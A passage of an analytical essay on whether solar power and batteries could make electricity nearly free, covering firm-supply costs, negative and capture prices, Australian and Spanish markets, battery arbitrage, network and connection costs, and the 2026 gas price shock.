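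Most solar power with batteries is far from round-the-clock today. Solar supplied just over 10% of the world's electricity in the first half of 2026, according to pv magazine's *Battery boom brings round-the-clock solar closer, Ember says* (2026). Ember estimates that new batteries could move 34% of the daily output from the year's new solar into hours without sun. In California, solar and batteries met over a quarter of demand between 7 and 9 p.m., according to Balkan Green Energy News' *Batteries meet 25% of non-sunny power demand in California, Bulgaria* (2026). Meeting the evening peak is the easy and profitable part of round-the-clock supply, because the batteries that do it are used almost every day.

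The state-owned developer Masdar (2026) plans a much more ambitious project in Abu Dhabi, which would supply a continuous gigawatt from 5.2 gigawatts of panels and 19 gigawatt-hours of batteries, almost the same proportions as in Ember's calculation. Masdar expects the $6.1 billion project to be operating in 2027 and secured the financing in July 2026. Satellite images that month showed workers still clearing the 60-square-kilometre site, next to the existing Al Dhafra solar farm, according to the energy newsletter MEES.

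The buyer hasn't given a price. When the partners announced the project, an executive at the state utility said only that it would be competitive (pv magazine, *Masdar, EWEC announce 5 GW/19 GWh solar-plus-storage project in Abu Dhabi*, 2025). Dardour and colleagues estimate about $70 per megawatt-hour, assuming a cost of $5.94 billion, 5% interest and a 20-year life. On those assumptions, repaying the investment accounts for about $54 of that, and upkeep presumably explains most of the rest.

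The neighbouring Al Dhafra farm, which doesn't have to supply power at night, won its contract with a bid of 1.35 cents per kilowatt-hour, or $13.50 per megawatt-hour (PV Tech, *Abu Dhabi claims record low US$0.0135/kWh solar tariff*). A constant supply therefore costs about five times as much as a daytime one in Abu Dhabi, one of the best places on Earth for solar power. It is also the kind of place Kokotajlo had in mind when he narrowed his forecast to data centres on empty, sunny land. A data centre there could avoid many of the costs of a long-distance grid, but at $70 per megawatt-hour its electricity would not be nearly free.

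### How far is firm power from a tenfold fall?

Suppose Ember's system, with 6 kilowatts of panels and 17 kilowatt-hours of batteries for each kilowatt of steady supply, meets 97% of demand in a sunny place, and Brown's generator supplies the other 3%. The owner pays 8% a year on the solar farm and 10% on the batteries, which wear out sooner. The first row below uses world average costs for 2025. For the other two, solar and battery costs fall at different rates until 2036, while the backup cost stays at about $18. All results are in 2025 dollars per megawatt-hour.

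| | Solar and batteries | With backup |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 costs | 66 | 84 |
| 2036, if solar falls 6% a year and batteries 10% | 28 | 46 |
| 2036, if solar falls 12% a year and batteries 18% | 12 | 31 |

The rates in the last row are close to the long-run trends for both technologies. At those rates, the cost of solar and batteries falls only about fivefold, and the cost of firm power with backup falls less than threefold. By then, backup costs more than the panels and batteries together. A planner would build more panels and batteries and use existing gas plants where possible, so the actual cost could be somewhat lower. Getting the total down to $8.40, a tenth of the 2025 cost, would also require very cheap backup or customers who tolerate occasional power cuts.

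Dardour and colleagues expect slower progress. They project that the cost of meeting 95% of demand at good sites will fall by about 40% between 2025 and 2035, reaching $59 per megawatt-hour in Las Vegas and $33 at the cheapest site. They regard such estimates as an upper bound, because a large grid can pool different kinds of weather, power plants and demand. Each solar farm therefore doesn't have to provide a constant supply by itself. Pooling should lower the cost of reliability, but it requires power lines and can't reduce the total cost below the cost of generation.

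China comes closest to nearly free firm power because its equipment is cheap. Dardour and colleagues simulated adding batteries and extra panels to 252 Chinese solar farms that opened in 2024. At the best of these farms, a steady supply would cost $30 per megawatt-hour at 90% reliability, $34 at 95% and $46 at 99%. Deserts and the tropics come next because they have strong sunshine and little seasonal variation, although high interest rates in many poorer countries cancel part of this advantage. Northern Europe is much further from nearly free solar power unless it relies mainly on wind, hydropower or imports in winter. Even the cheapest Chinese supply would cost twice the $15 that would be nearly free for a customer paying $150 today, and that excludes the cost of delivering it over the grid.

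## Why do hours of free electricity not make electricity free?

Wholesale electricity prices are already zero or negative for hundreds of hours a year in several countries, mostly when it is sunny. But solar farms have to recover their costs in the hours when prices are above zero, which limits how many more hours can become free.

### One price for each hour

In a typical wholesale market, generators offer their output for each hour of the next day at the lowest price they will accept. The market operator accepts the cheapest offers first and keeps going until supply meets demand. The last offer accepted sets the price that all the chosen generators receive, even those that offered to sell for less.

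In a hypothetical market, demand is 30 gigawatts, and generators offer 10 gigawatts of nuclear power at $10 per megawatt-hour, 10 of coal at $40 and 20 of gas at $90. After sunset, meeting demand requires gas, so every generator that sells power gets $90. At noon, 15 gigawatts of solar replace the gas, and coal sets the price at $40. With 25 gigawatts of solar, nuclear sets it at $10. Once solar can meet all 30 gigawatts of demand, the price falls to about zero, because solar farms have almost no marginal cost and their owners would rather sell for very little than not sell at all.

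Electricity prices can go below zero because some generators will pay to keep running. A coal or nuclear plant that stops at noon may not be able to restart by evening. A wind or solar farm that gets a subsidy for each unit it produces still makes money when the price is slightly negative, and most rooftop panels feed the grid whatever the price. In Spain, the price fell to −€58.60 per megawatt-hour around midday on 21 February 2026 (pv magazine, 2026), even though solar was producing only 15.6 gigawatts and demand was 24.6 gigawatts.

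Market rules matter too. Many older German renewable plants lose their subsidy once prices have been negative for six hours, and Italy doesn't allow negative prices in its day-ahead market, according to pv Europe.

| Market | Period | Hours below zero | Share of all hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 2024 | 457 | 5% |
| Germany | 2025 | 573 | 7% |
| Spain | 2025 | 555 | 6% |
| Spain | January–March 2026 | 397 | 18% |
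| Portugal | January–March 2026 | 222 | 10% |

The German counts come from *The electricity market in 2025* (2026) by SMARD, the regulator's data service, and the Spanish count for early 2026 comes from Montel's *European electricity market summary Q1 2026*. Spain had only 48 such hours in the first quarter of 2025. France had reached a record 800 hours at or below zero by early October 2026, about one hour in eight of the year to that point, according to the headline of *France hits record 800 hours of negative, zero electricity prices* (2026).

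Hours of free electricity can do little to lower the average price, as Germany shows. It had 116 more hours of negative prices in 2025 than in 2024, yet its average wholesale price rose by 14%, to €89 per megawatt-hour. The number of hours with prices above €100 rose by half, to 3,494, or 40% of the year. Even if prices in all 573 hours with negative prices would otherwise have been average, making those hours free would lower the yearly average by only about 6.5%.

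Expensive and free hours often fall on the same day. DNV's *Power Markets Weekly* (2026) reports that in one week, Spanish and Portuguese prices were around zero or below for about 40% of the hours. In another week, DNV found days when prices peaked above €100 in the morning and evening and dropped to about zero in between.

Solar can still lower the average price a lot where it displaces gas in enough hours. pv Europe reports an Ember estimate that gas plants set the Spanish price in 52% of hours in 2021 and 9% in the first five months of 2026. In March 2026, when the Hormuz crisis had made gas expensive, the average price was €42 per megawatt-hour in Spain and €143 in Italy. This is good evidence that renewables can make wholesale power cheap, but it doesn't show whether anyone will keep building solar farms at such prices.

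### Solar farms lower their own price

A solar farm doesn't receive the average price. Its capture price is the average over the hours when it actually produces, weighted by how much it produces in each:

capture price = sum of (price × output) ÷ total output

A wind or solar farm's capture rate is the average price it receives for its output divided by the average price over all hours. A farm that sells half its output at $40 and half at zero receives $20 on average. If the average price over all hours is $60, its capture rate is 33%.

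All the solar farms in a region produce at about the same time, so each new one lowers the price for the others. In *The market value of variable renewables* (2013), the energy economist Lion Hirth estimated this effect for wind and solar using earlier studies, market data and a model of the European power market. He found that the average price wind power earns falls from 110% of the average electricity price when there is hardly any wind power to 50–80% when wind supplies 30% of electricity. Solar falls to that level at a share of only 15%, because its output is concentrated in fewer hours.

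Javier López Prol, Karl Steininger and David Zilberman found the same effect in California in their 2020 paper, *The cannibalization effect of wind and solar in the California wholesale electricity market*, which used hourly prices from January 2013 to June 2017. More solar lowered solar's earnings per megawatt-hour, both in dollars and relative to the average price (its capture rate). The effect was stronger when demand was low and solar's share was already high. More wind also lowered solar's capture rate, but more solar tended to raise wind's capture rate, at least when solar's share was high and demand was low.

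The value of solar power has since fallen much further in Spain. The analytics firm Modo Energy's *What to Expect for Solar in Spring 2026* (2026) puts the Spanish solar capture price at €61 per megawatt-hour in spring 2023 and €16.80 in 2025, with the capture rate falling from 83% to 54%. If the prices and rates cover the same months, the average price of electricity fell from about €73 to €31. Had the capture rate stayed at 83%, solar farms would have earned about €26. So most of the drop came from lower electricity prices overall, which solar only partly caused, and the rest from solar's growing concentration in the cheapest hours.

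A capture rate of 54% is no worse than Hirth's results suggest. According to pv magazine's *Solar approaches 3 TW, but the industry faces new challenges*, Spain's panels could theoretically cover at least 31% of its electricity demand. That is twice the share at which Hirth expected capture rates of 50–80%.

### What an investor needs

The example plant from earlier needs $32 per megawatt-hour on average to cover its costs. If it sells 40% of its output for nothing, the other 60% has to bring in all the money, so it must sell for $32 ÷ 0.6, or about $53. In general:

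price needed in paid hours = levelised cost ÷ (1 − share of output sold for nothing)

| Share of output sold for nothing | Needed if the plant costs $32 per megawatt-hour | Needed if it costs $16 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 32 | 16 |
| 20% | 40 | 20 |
| 40% | 53 | 27 |
| 60% | 80 | 40 |
| 80% | 160 | 80 |

Negative prices make this worse. If the owner kept producing at −$10 during the 40% of output that earns nothing, the rest would have to sell for $60. An owner without a subsidy will switch the plant off instead, which brings the required price back to $53. Switching off output that the grid can't use is called curtailment, and for the investor it is the same as selling that output for nothing. Grid operators also order curtailment when power lines are full. Modo Energy reports that curtailment of Spanish solar set new records in spring 2025.

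The second column implies that if the price in the paid hours stays at $53 and the cost of solar halves, a new plant can break even while giving away 70% of its output instead of 40%. Developers will therefore keep building until free hours take up about that much of their production. Cheaper solar then adds free hours at midday but hardly changes the price in the remaining hours, because gas plants or batteries set it.

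When farms don't earn enough in the hours when electricity sells for a positive price, investors stop building them. The existing farms keep running, so low prices can last for years. Prices recover only when demand grows, other plants close or somebody adds storage. In pv magazine's *Spain records 397 hours of negatives prices in Q1* (2026), the Spanish solar association UNEF calls the imbalance between supply and demand temporary and expects new electricity-intensive demand within three to five years. UNEF has a motive to be optimistic because its members own many of the plants.

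Spain already seems close to the point where building solar plants stops making sense without other income. A capture price of €16.80 (about $19) is well below what the example plant needs. Most developers try to avoid such prices by selling their output in advance through long-term contracts, but the buyers know about those prices too. Diari Catalunya's *Prices for major solar electricity contracts in Spain drop to lowest level* reports that the average Spanish solar contract fell 17% in a year, to €32.50 (about $38) at the end of 2025, compared with €49.70 in Germany and €63.40 in France. Kumar's *Global Solar Additions Set for First Decline in 2026* reports a finding by the research firm S&P Global that contract prices in Spain and Germany are well below what solar costs would justify.

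### Does a falling capture price mean solar is getting too expensive?

In *Decreasing market value of variable renewables can be avoided by policy action* (2021), Tom Brown and Lina Reichenberg argue that capture prices fall largely because of the way governments support renewables. They disagree with some economists who have read the fall as a limit on how much solar and wind a grid can sensibly use.

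Their reasoning starts from the investor's condition that, in the long run, developers build until their earnings just cover their costs. If a solar farm costs $32 per megawatt-hour and the government adds a subsidy of $12, developers will build until the capture price falls to $20, which is the cost minus the subsidy. A $20 subsidy would lower the capture price to $12. The same would happen to any technology that a government pushed into the market, including one that runs day and night.

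A government could instead get a similar mix of plants by taxing carbon dioxide. The tax makes coal and gas plants more expensive to run, so prices rise in the hours when those plants are needed. Developers respond by building more solar and wind, but only while the market price covers their costs, so the capture price settles at about $32. In Brown and Reichenberg's simulations, wind and solar could supply more than 80% of electricity this way and still cover their costs.

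Two grids with nearly the same plants and total cost can therefore have very different capture prices. Whether a system is getting more expensive can only be judged from an estimate of its total cost, not from a low capture price alone.

This seems right in theory, but it describes a market that has had time to adjust. Spain built solar farms faster than demand grew, and the long-run result is little help to a developer who borrowed expecting €61. The argument also doesn't support the case for free electricity, because somebody pays the $32 under either a subsidy or a carbon tax. A subsidy lowers customers' prices, and taxpayers make up the difference. Under a carbon tax, customers pay the full cost in their bills, though the government can return the tax revenue to them.

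### China stops guaranteeing the price

China tested the investor's condition on a very large scale in mid-2025, when it moved new solar farms from guaranteed prices to competitive bidding and market prices. Under a guaranteed price, a developer gets the same price for electricity at noon as at any other time and can ignore the capture price. Developers rushed to finish projects before the change, and construction slowed sharply in the second half of the year.

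Kumar reports that S&P Global expects China's installations to drop from about 300 gigawatts in 2025 to about 200 in 2026. The industry association SolarPower Europe expects a smaller fall of 24%. On its count, covered in TaiyangNews' *Global Solar PV Installs Hit 664 GW In 2025; 8% Drop Ahead* (2026), world installations would fall by 8%, from a record 664 gigawatts in 2025 to 612 in 2026, the first decline in more than two decades. (Counts of solar capacity differ partly because some measure the panels and others the smaller output of the inverters. IEA-PVPS's *Snapshot of Global PV Markets* (2026) gives 698 gigawatts for 2025, and IRENA gives 511.)

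China installed 382 of the 664 gigawatts, so a 24% fall there would remove about 92. For the world total to fall by only 52, installations elsewhere would have to grow by about 14%. The decline is mainly in China, and it partly reflects timing, because the rush in early 2025 brought forward projects that would otherwise have opened later. SolarPower Europe expects the world to pass its 2025 record in 2027. In its high scenario, installations rise to 724 gigawatts in 2026.

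One weak year would hardly affect the cost of panels. The world has about 3,000 gigawatts of solar, so another 612 would increase the total by a fifth. At the learning rate Lafond and colleagues estimated, costs would fall by about 7%, almost as much as if installations had stayed at 664 gigawatts. But costs would fall more slowly if other governments withdrew their guarantees and developers everywhere couldn't earn enough at noon, because they would buy fewer panels.

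### Australia's three free hours

Since 1 July 2026, some Australian households have been able to use electricity for free in the middle of the day. The environmental writer Bill McKibben welcomed the scheme as power "too cheap to meter" (McKibben, in *How about Free?*), though its details are less like what Strauss predicted.

The scheme is called the Solar Sharer Offer. According to the Australian Energy Regulator (AER) fact sheet *Solar Sharer Offer* (2026), it is open to households with smart meters in New South Wales, South Australia and South East Queensland, and retailers with more than 1,000 customers there must offer it. Households don't need solar panels, but they have to sign up. The free period runs from 11 a.m. to 2 p.m., or from noon to 3 p.m. in South Australia, and covers up to 24 kilowatt-hours a day, roughly what a household of five uses in a day. Rewiring Australia's *Australia's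 Solar Sharer Offer* (2026) adds that Victoria was due to join on 1 October.

Households pay for the free hours in the other 21. The AER estimated how much money retailers would lose by giving away midday power, including the cost of the network that delivers it, and added that amount to the charges for the rest of the day. In its draft decision in March, this made other hours 1 to 4 cents per kilowatt-hour more expensive. (These are Australian cents; an Australian dollar is worth about 69 US cents.)

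The total therefore doesn't change for a typical customer. In the part of New South Wales that the network company Ausgrid serves, a household that uses 3,900 kilowatt-hours a year at the usual times pays AU$1,893 both with the free hours and on the ordinary tariff that varies by time of day. AER's *Information Kit Default Market Offer 2026–27* (2026) lists matching prices for the two tariffs in every region.

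Households can still save money by changing when they use power. Moving 2 kilowatt-hours a day into the free hours from a period when they cost 40 cents each (an illustrative rate) would save a household about AU$290 a year, or 15% of that bill. If the same household used no power at midday, it would pay AU$39 to AU$156 more than on the ordinary tariff, according to the draft figures. The AER's statement that people who can't shift their use shouldn't lose out holds only for those whose midday use is already about average.

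Parkinson (2026), in *AEMO says batteries, big and small, cutting power prices*, reports that the offer is already causing a major jump in demand at 11 a.m. each day. Moving use to the middle of the day may make the whole system cheaper to run, because gas plants don't have to supply that power at 7 p.m. But the AER based its estimate of lost revenue on ordinary consumption patterns. If many households shift a lot of their use, retailers will give away more than the AER allowed for, and charges in other hours may have to rise unless the system savings cover the difference.

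Retailers may also lose their source of free power. *Batteries start to drive up midday prices* (Leitch, 2026) reports that in October 2026, Australian midday wholesale prices rose from about zero to AU$25–30 per megawatt-hour over a month. This increase outweighed the fall in evening prices.

### Batteries bring the prices together

A battery owner makes money by buying power when it is cheap and selling it when it is expensive. Buying raises the midday price and selling lowers the evening price, so each new battery narrows the gap that all batteries profit from. Similarly, each new solar farm lowers the midday price that all solar farms receive.

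Chile has enough solar power to cover, in theory, more than 18% of its demand. Its grid operator sets prices from power plants' running costs instead of taking bids, so midday prices can fall to zero but no lower. As batteries have shifted solar power into later hours, very low prices have spread beyond midday, and batteries have reduced their own earnings.

Australia's figures show how fast it can happen. These are for April to June in each year, from AEMO's *Quarterly Energy Dynamics Q2 2026* (2026), by the national market operator, and from Energy-Storage.news' *NEM battery price spreads fall 85% in a year*:

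| Eastern Australia, April–June | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average output of large batteries, megawatts | 162 | 476 |
| Share of intervals in which batteries set the price | 17% | 36% |
| Gap between buying and selling price, AU$ per megawatt-hour | 342 | 51 |
| Net revenue of all large batteries, AU$ million | 130.5 | 57.5 |
| Average wholesale price, AU$ per megawatt-hour | 140 | 74 |

Batteries delivered almost three times as much electricity but earned less than half as much. Customers benefited because the average wholesale price nearly halved, though more wind power and mild weather also helped lower it. Battery earnings also depend on the season. In January to March 2026, batteries had earned more than twice as much as a year before, according to Energy-Storage.news.

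The AU$51 gap between midday and evening prices is about US$35. A battery bought at the world average price needs to earn roughly US$38 for each megawatt-hour it delivers, even if it empties every day. Australia's fleet wasn't emptying daily. It delivered about 11.4 gigawatt-hours a day, less than the capacity of the batteries that had started commissioning in the previous year alone. By this rough measure, a new battery that relied only on the price gap would have lost money that quarter. Investors may still build more if they expect battery costs to keep falling or can earn money from other grid services, but the gap can't stay below the cost of storage for long.

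The same logic suggests what prices would be once batteries are plentiful. If new solar farms have no subsidy and need $32 per megawatt-hour, the midday price has to average about $32, or nobody will build them. Australian batteries returned about 83% of the electricity they took in, so a battery owner who buys at $32 spends about $39 on each megawatt-hour sold. Adding $38 for the battery itself gives an evening price of about $77. Some bright spring days would still have free hours, but prices on dull days would have to be higher to make up for them. Cheaper panels and batteries would lower both the midday and evening prices, but having more free hours would not.

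Batteries that run for a few hours are also little help during long spells of bad weather. On 21 and 22 June 2026, South Australia had cold, still weather and limited imports from its neighbours. Prices went above AU$10,000 per megawatt-hour in many intervals and briefly hit the legal maximum of AU$20,300. Those two days accounted for AU$13 of the state's AU$86 average price for the quarter. Across eastern Australia, gas plants had been running at their lowest April–June level since 2003, but on 22 June they produced about three times their average for the quarter.

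## Why do bills fall less than generation costs?

Even if wholesale electricity were always free, most customers would still get a bill, because it also covers wires, the retailer's charges and taxes. Cheaper solar panels do little to reduce these costs.

### The parts of a bill

High-voltage transmission lines carry electricity over long distances, and lower-voltage distribution lines take it from there to the customer. A retailer buys the electricity in bulk and handles billing and debts. Governments then add taxes and levies.

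*Industriestrompreise* (2026), by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), gives average electricity prices for April 2025. The household uses 3,500 kilowatt-hours a year and the factory 24 million. The last column shows prices for the same factory if it claims every available discount on network charges, levies and taxes.

| Euro cents per kilowatt-hour | Household | Factory, no discounts | Factory, all discounts |
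|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity and the retailer's costs | 15.84 | 11.42 | 11.42 |
| Networks and metering | 11.50 | 4.31 | 0.89 |
| Levies and local fees | 4.26 | 1.31 | 0.25 |
| Electricity tax | 2.05 | 2.05 | 0.05 |
| Value-added tax | 6.39 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 40.05 | 19.09 | 12.61 |

The average German household electricity price fell to 37.0 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2026, according to the energy industry association BDEW (2026). Electricity and retail make up 41% of that, networks 25%, and taxes and levies 34%. Network charges fell by 1.7 cents, but the cost of running the networks may not have fallen, because the government gave the transmission companies €6.5 billion towards their costs for the year (Munich Airport, *Zuschuss zu den Übertragungsnetzkosten 2026*).

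The consumer federation vzbv (2026) points out that the 25% understates network costs, because some of them are listed under levies. One levy pays for cables to offshore wind farms, and another mainly covers other users' network discounts. Including both brings the network share to about 32%.

In 2025, US households paid an average of 17.30 cents per kilowatt-hour, industrial customers paid 8.62 cents, and the average for all customers was 13.63 cents, according to *Factors affecting electricity prices* by the EIA, the government's energy statistics agency. Statista's *Distribution of the average electricity price in the United States in 2022*, which uses EIA figures, attributes almost 62% of the price to generation and about a quarter to distribution, leaving about 13% for transmission. This split doesn't show retail costs or taxes separately.

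If those shares still hold, generation costs about 8.5 cents per kilowatt-hour. That is almost the same as the industrial price, which fits the EIA's statement that industrial customers generally pay close to the wholesale price. A household would pay slightly more than 8.5 cents per kilowatt-hour for everything else.

Most of the network cost is for local wires. Distribution accounts for 37% of the average Swiss bill and the national transmission grid for 5%, according to Swissgrid's *Strompreis 2026*. Building solar farms closer to cities would therefore avoid only a small part of delivery costs.

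### How much free electricity would save

In the example put to Kokotajlo in 2021, wires made up 44% of the cost, so free generation would make electricity only 2.3 times cheaper. More generally, if a share n of the bill stays the same and the rest becomes k times cheaper,

new price ÷ old price = n + (1 − n) ÷ k

If costs other than generation make up 44% of the price (n = 0.44) and stay the same while generation becomes ten times cheaper, the customer still pays 0.44 + 0.056, or about half the old price. The price can fall tenfold only if n is below 0.1.

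The table applies this to current bills and assumes that generation is free. For Germany, it also assumes that the retailer charges nothing for its own services and that value-added tax falls with the price, so it slightly overstates the savings.

| Customer | Share of the price that remains | Price falls by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| The example from 2021 | 44% | 2.3 |
| Average US customer | 38% | 2.6 |
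| US household | about 51% | 2.0 |
| German household | 53% | 1.9 |
| German factory, no discounts | 40% | 2.5 |
| German factory, all discounts | 9% | 10.6 |

The factory that gets every discount is the only customer here whose electricity could become nearly free. Its discounts don't reduce the cost of running the network, and other customers make up much of the difference through a levy. The same discounts couldn't be given to every customer, because nobody would be left to cover the network's costs.

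Generation won't be free by 2036, so actual savings will be smaller. Under the fastest cost declines considered earlier, firm solar power with backup falls from $84 to $31 per megawatt-hour. The starting cost is close to the US generation cost of about $85. If US households got the whole saving and the rest of their bill stayed the same, their price would fall 31% in ten years, from $173 to about $120 per megawatt-hour. This estimate is generous because it assumes a sunny site and world average equipment prices, which are well below US prices.

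### Why the wires are getting more expensive

The formula assumes that network costs stay the same, but in the United States they have been rising. After inflation, the average household electricity price was 3% higher in 2025 than in 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Electricity* (2026). Prices varied a lot between states and fell in 29 of them. The report attributes many of the changes to gas prices and the growing cost of maintaining transmission and distribution systems. Private utilities' inflation-adjusted spending on wires rose, while their generation costs fell.

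Much of the American grid is old, and the consultancy Brattle estimated in 2025 that replacing transmission equipment more than 50 years old costs over $10 billion a year. Utilities are also protecting their lines against storms and fires, for example by burying them, insulating them or clearing more trees. At the Californian utility PG&E, wildfire work adds about 5 cents per kilowatt-hour to customers' bills, according to the industry training company EUCI. That is about 80% of the average cost of generating electricity at a new American solar farm, which is 6.2 cents per kilowatt-hour.

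Network costs also depend on the busiest hours of the year. A utility must build lines and transformers large enough for the hottest summer evening or coldest winter morning, even if half that capacity is unused the rest of the time. Solar panels reduce the electricity a neighbourhood takes from the grid at noon, but if demand there peaks after sunset, the neighbourhood still needs the same wires.

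When utilities replace or add equipment, they pay much more than they used to. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie estimated in 2025 that prices for large transformers in the United States had risen more than 70% since 2019, and buyers were waiting over two years for them. Demand had grown faster than factories could expand.

New transmission lines also add to bills. Private US utilities invested $32.6 billion in transmission in 2024 and expected to invest $39.9 billion in 2025, a 22% increase, according to *Industry Data* from EEI, their trade association. Regulators usually let these utilities earn a profit on whatever they invest, so they have little reason to choose cheaper alternatives. Robots could reduce the cost of digging trenches and clearing trees, but utilities would still pay for copper, transformers, land and insurance.

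### Waiting for a connection

A cheap power plant can't lower anyone's bill until it has a grid connection. The American Public Power Association reported that Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government research centre, found 2,061 gigawatts of generation and storage waiting to connect at the end of 2025. That is about one and a half times the capacity of all existing US power plants. It includes 773 gigawatts of solar, 749 of storage, 253 of gas and 220 of wind.

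The queue has shrunk from a peak of nearly 2,600 gigawatts at the end of 2023. New federal rules may have helped, but developers also withdrew more than 750 gigawatts in 2025, so a shorter queue doesn't mean more plants are getting built. Over the year, solar in the queue fell by 19%, while gas rose by 86%. The data company S&P Global (2026) separately counted 1,740 gigawatts waiting in June 2026, and attributes the falling share of renewables partly to the faster phase-out of their tax credits.

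Most of these projects will never open. Of the capacity proposed in applications between 2000 and 2020, only 13% was running by the end of 2025 and 75% had been withdrawn. Many projects drop out even after signing a connection agreement. Those that do open typically take more than five years from application to operation, so a typical project that applies now won't produce power before 2032. Unless the process gets faster, cheaper panels will have few years to affect bills by 2036. Several grid operators signed record amounts of connection agreements in 2025, which is some sign that it is getting faster.

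Connecting to the grid is also expensive. PV Tech's *80% of energy projects withdraw from ‘inefficient’ US grid queues* reports that the Berkeley researchers found an average connection cost of $243 per kilowatt for solar. For completed projects of all kinds, the cost was 44% higher in 2019–2023 than in the previous five years. At the 7% capital charge and sunny site used earlier for the US benchmark farm, $243 per kilowatt adds about $8 per megawatt-hour. That alone is more than $4.80, the total cost per megawatt-hour at which the farm's electricity would be nearly free.

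### What the 2026 gas shock did to bills

War broke out between the United States, Israel and Iran on 28 February 2026 and closed the Strait of Hormuz to most shipping. The strait normally carries about a fifth of the world's trade in liquefied natural gas. Traffic was still about 90% below normal in the summer, according to 凤凰网's *全球能源，为何越来越“脆”？* (2026), a Chinese news report. Gas prices rose sharply, and so did electricity prices in places where gas plants often set them.

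A gas plant that turns half the heat in its fuel into electricity burns two megawatt-hours of gas for each megawatt-hour of electricity it sells. If gas becomes €20 more expensive per megawatt-hour, the plant's electricity costs €40 more. If gas sets the electricity price in 80% of hours, the average price rises by about €32. If it sets the price in only 9% of hours, as Ember estimated for Spain in early 2026, the average rises by less than €4.

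Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem, caps what suppliers can charge households on standard tariffs. For a typical household using both gas and electricity, the cap rose from £1,477 a year in the spring to £1,663 in July (Newport, 2026, *Summary of changes to energy price cap*), then to £1,723 in October. The October cap allows 13% more for wholesale gas and 10% more for wholesale electricity than the previous one, because gas still helps set power prices (Ofgem, 2026, *Energy price cap (default tariff) update from 1 October 2026*). Heatwaves and weak wind also contributed.

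Networks' share of the British price cap fell from 28% in the spring to 24% in October because gas became more expensive, while their cost stayed at about £414. Gas was also expensive in 2022, the year the US breakdown covers. In a year with cheap gas, networks would probably make up more than 38% of the average US price, and free generation would save less.

British wind and solar power had avoided £5.9 billion of gas imports since the crisis began, according to Carbon Brief's *Wind and solar save UK from gas imports worth £5.9bn* (2026), published at the end of September. Customers don't automatically get all of that saving, because a wind farm without a fixed-price contract gets the same high price as a gas plant.

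German households did better, with new gas contracts rising by 1.2 cents per kilowatt-hour between January and May while new electricity contracts fell by 0.3 cents, according to BDEW's *Quick-Check Gas- und Strompreise* (2026). BDEW's *Konjunktur und Energieverbrauch* (2026) reports that wholesale electricity prices rose less than gas prices after the closure. The next-day price for peak hours, 8 a.m. to 8 p.m. on weekdays, when solar panels produce most of their power, was slightly lower than a year earlier. In April the average wholesale electricity price was only 1% higher than a year before, according to the solar energy society DGS (2026).

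Industrial customers had less protection. According to BDEW, the price of new contracts for small and medium-sized German factories rose 16% between February and August, from 16.0 to 18.6 cents.

The Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air estimates that fossil fuel importers worldwide had paid more than $330 billion extra by the end of August. Liu and Court (2026) report in *How the War in Iran Is Redrawing the Global Energy Map* that economies that had already reduced their use of fossil fuels coped better. In China, renewable projects built since 2020 avoided nearly $8 billion of fuel imports between March and July.

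A country can also avoid a gas shock without wind and solar. German wholesale power cost about €99 per megawatt-hour in March, a third more than in France, which relies mainly on nuclear power. Power was even cheaper in Spain, which has a large solar fleet, and much more expensive in Italy, which depends on gas. The crisis is good evidence that solar and wind can protect customers from expensive fuel, but much weaker evidence about whether they can push bills far below pre-crisis levels.

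### More electricity through the same wires

Most network costs are fixed, so optimists argue that using networks more would make each unit of electricity cheaper to deliver. A battery near customers can charge when the lines have spare capacity and discharge at the evening peak. Grid operators can also measure how hot a line is and let it carry more power in cool or windy weather. Customers could then use much more electricity before another line was needed.

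If a network delivered 50% more electricity at the same total cost, the cost of wires per unit would fall by a third. Wires make up 38% of the average American customer's bill, so the price per unit would fall by about 13%.

This saving is limited, though. If lines run at half their capacity on average, even perfect use would only double the amount they carry. The wires would then cost 19% of today's electricity price per unit. If generation were also free, the price would fall by a factor of just over five, which is well above 2.6 but only about half of the tenfold fall.

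The United States had 50.9 gigawatts of large-scale batteries by the end of March 2026, up 60% in a year, according to S&P Global's *US BATTERY STORAGE* (2026). But bills haven't fallen so far. EIA (2026) expects electricity generation to grow by about 4% between 2025 and 2027 and the average household price to rise by 9%, from 17.2 to 18.7 cents per kilowatt-hour. Inflation will account for much of that rise. Over the longer term, the agency's 2026 outlook has much higher retail prices than earlier editions, according to Synapse Energy Economics' *AEO 2026 shows the growing importance of electricity affordability across the economy* (2026). Forecasters could be underestimating batteries as they once underestimated solar, but for now the cost of expanding and repairing the network seems to outweigh the savings from batteries.

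### Leaving the grid

A household can also avoid network charges by making its own electricity. A German household avoids paying 37 cents for each kilowatt-hour it uses from its own roof, even though the wholesale price might be only 9 cents. This makes rooftop panels very attractive, but part of the saving is network costs and taxes that other people then have to cover.

Most owners also stay connected to the grid for nights and winters, and they pay for that connection. British customers on the standard tariff pay 26.32 pence per kilowatt-hour plus a fixed 54.83 pence a day, according to Ofgem's *Changes to energy price cap between 1 October and 31 December 2026* (2026). The fixed charge comes to £200 a year, almost a quarter of the electricity bill for a household using 2,500 kilowatt-hours.

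Disconnecting from the grid completely requires enough panels and batteries for nearly every day of the year. Ember's design for a sunny city (6 kilowatts of panels and 17 kilowatt-hours of batteries per kilowatt of demand) supplies power at $66 per megawatt-hour at large-project prices. Home systems cost far more to install for their size. If panels cost $3,000 per kilowatt and batteries $800 per kilowatt-hour (illustrative figures, plausible for an American home), power from the same design costs about $330 per megawatt-hour, nearly twice what the average US household pays for grid power.

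The best evidence that people can get cheap solar power quickly without waiting for a better grid comes from Pakistan, where panels are cheap to install and grid power is expensive and unreliable. Ember found that the country imported 17 gigawatts of solar panels in 2024, about twice as much as the year before and equal to more than a third of the capacity of all the power plants on its national grid. Households, farms and factories bought most of the panels themselves.

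Pakistan still has to pay for its old power system. The government had promised many power plants fixed payments whether or not they ran, so the grid's costs didn't fall as much as its sales. If 70% of a grid's costs are fixed and its sales fall by 20%, the fixed costs are spread over fewer units and the price per unit rises by 17.5%. The higher price gives more customers a reason to buy solar panels, which leaves the fixed costs to people who can't afford panels or don't have a roof. In 2025 the government proposed cutting what it pays new rooftop solar owners for surplus power from 27 rupees per unit to 10.

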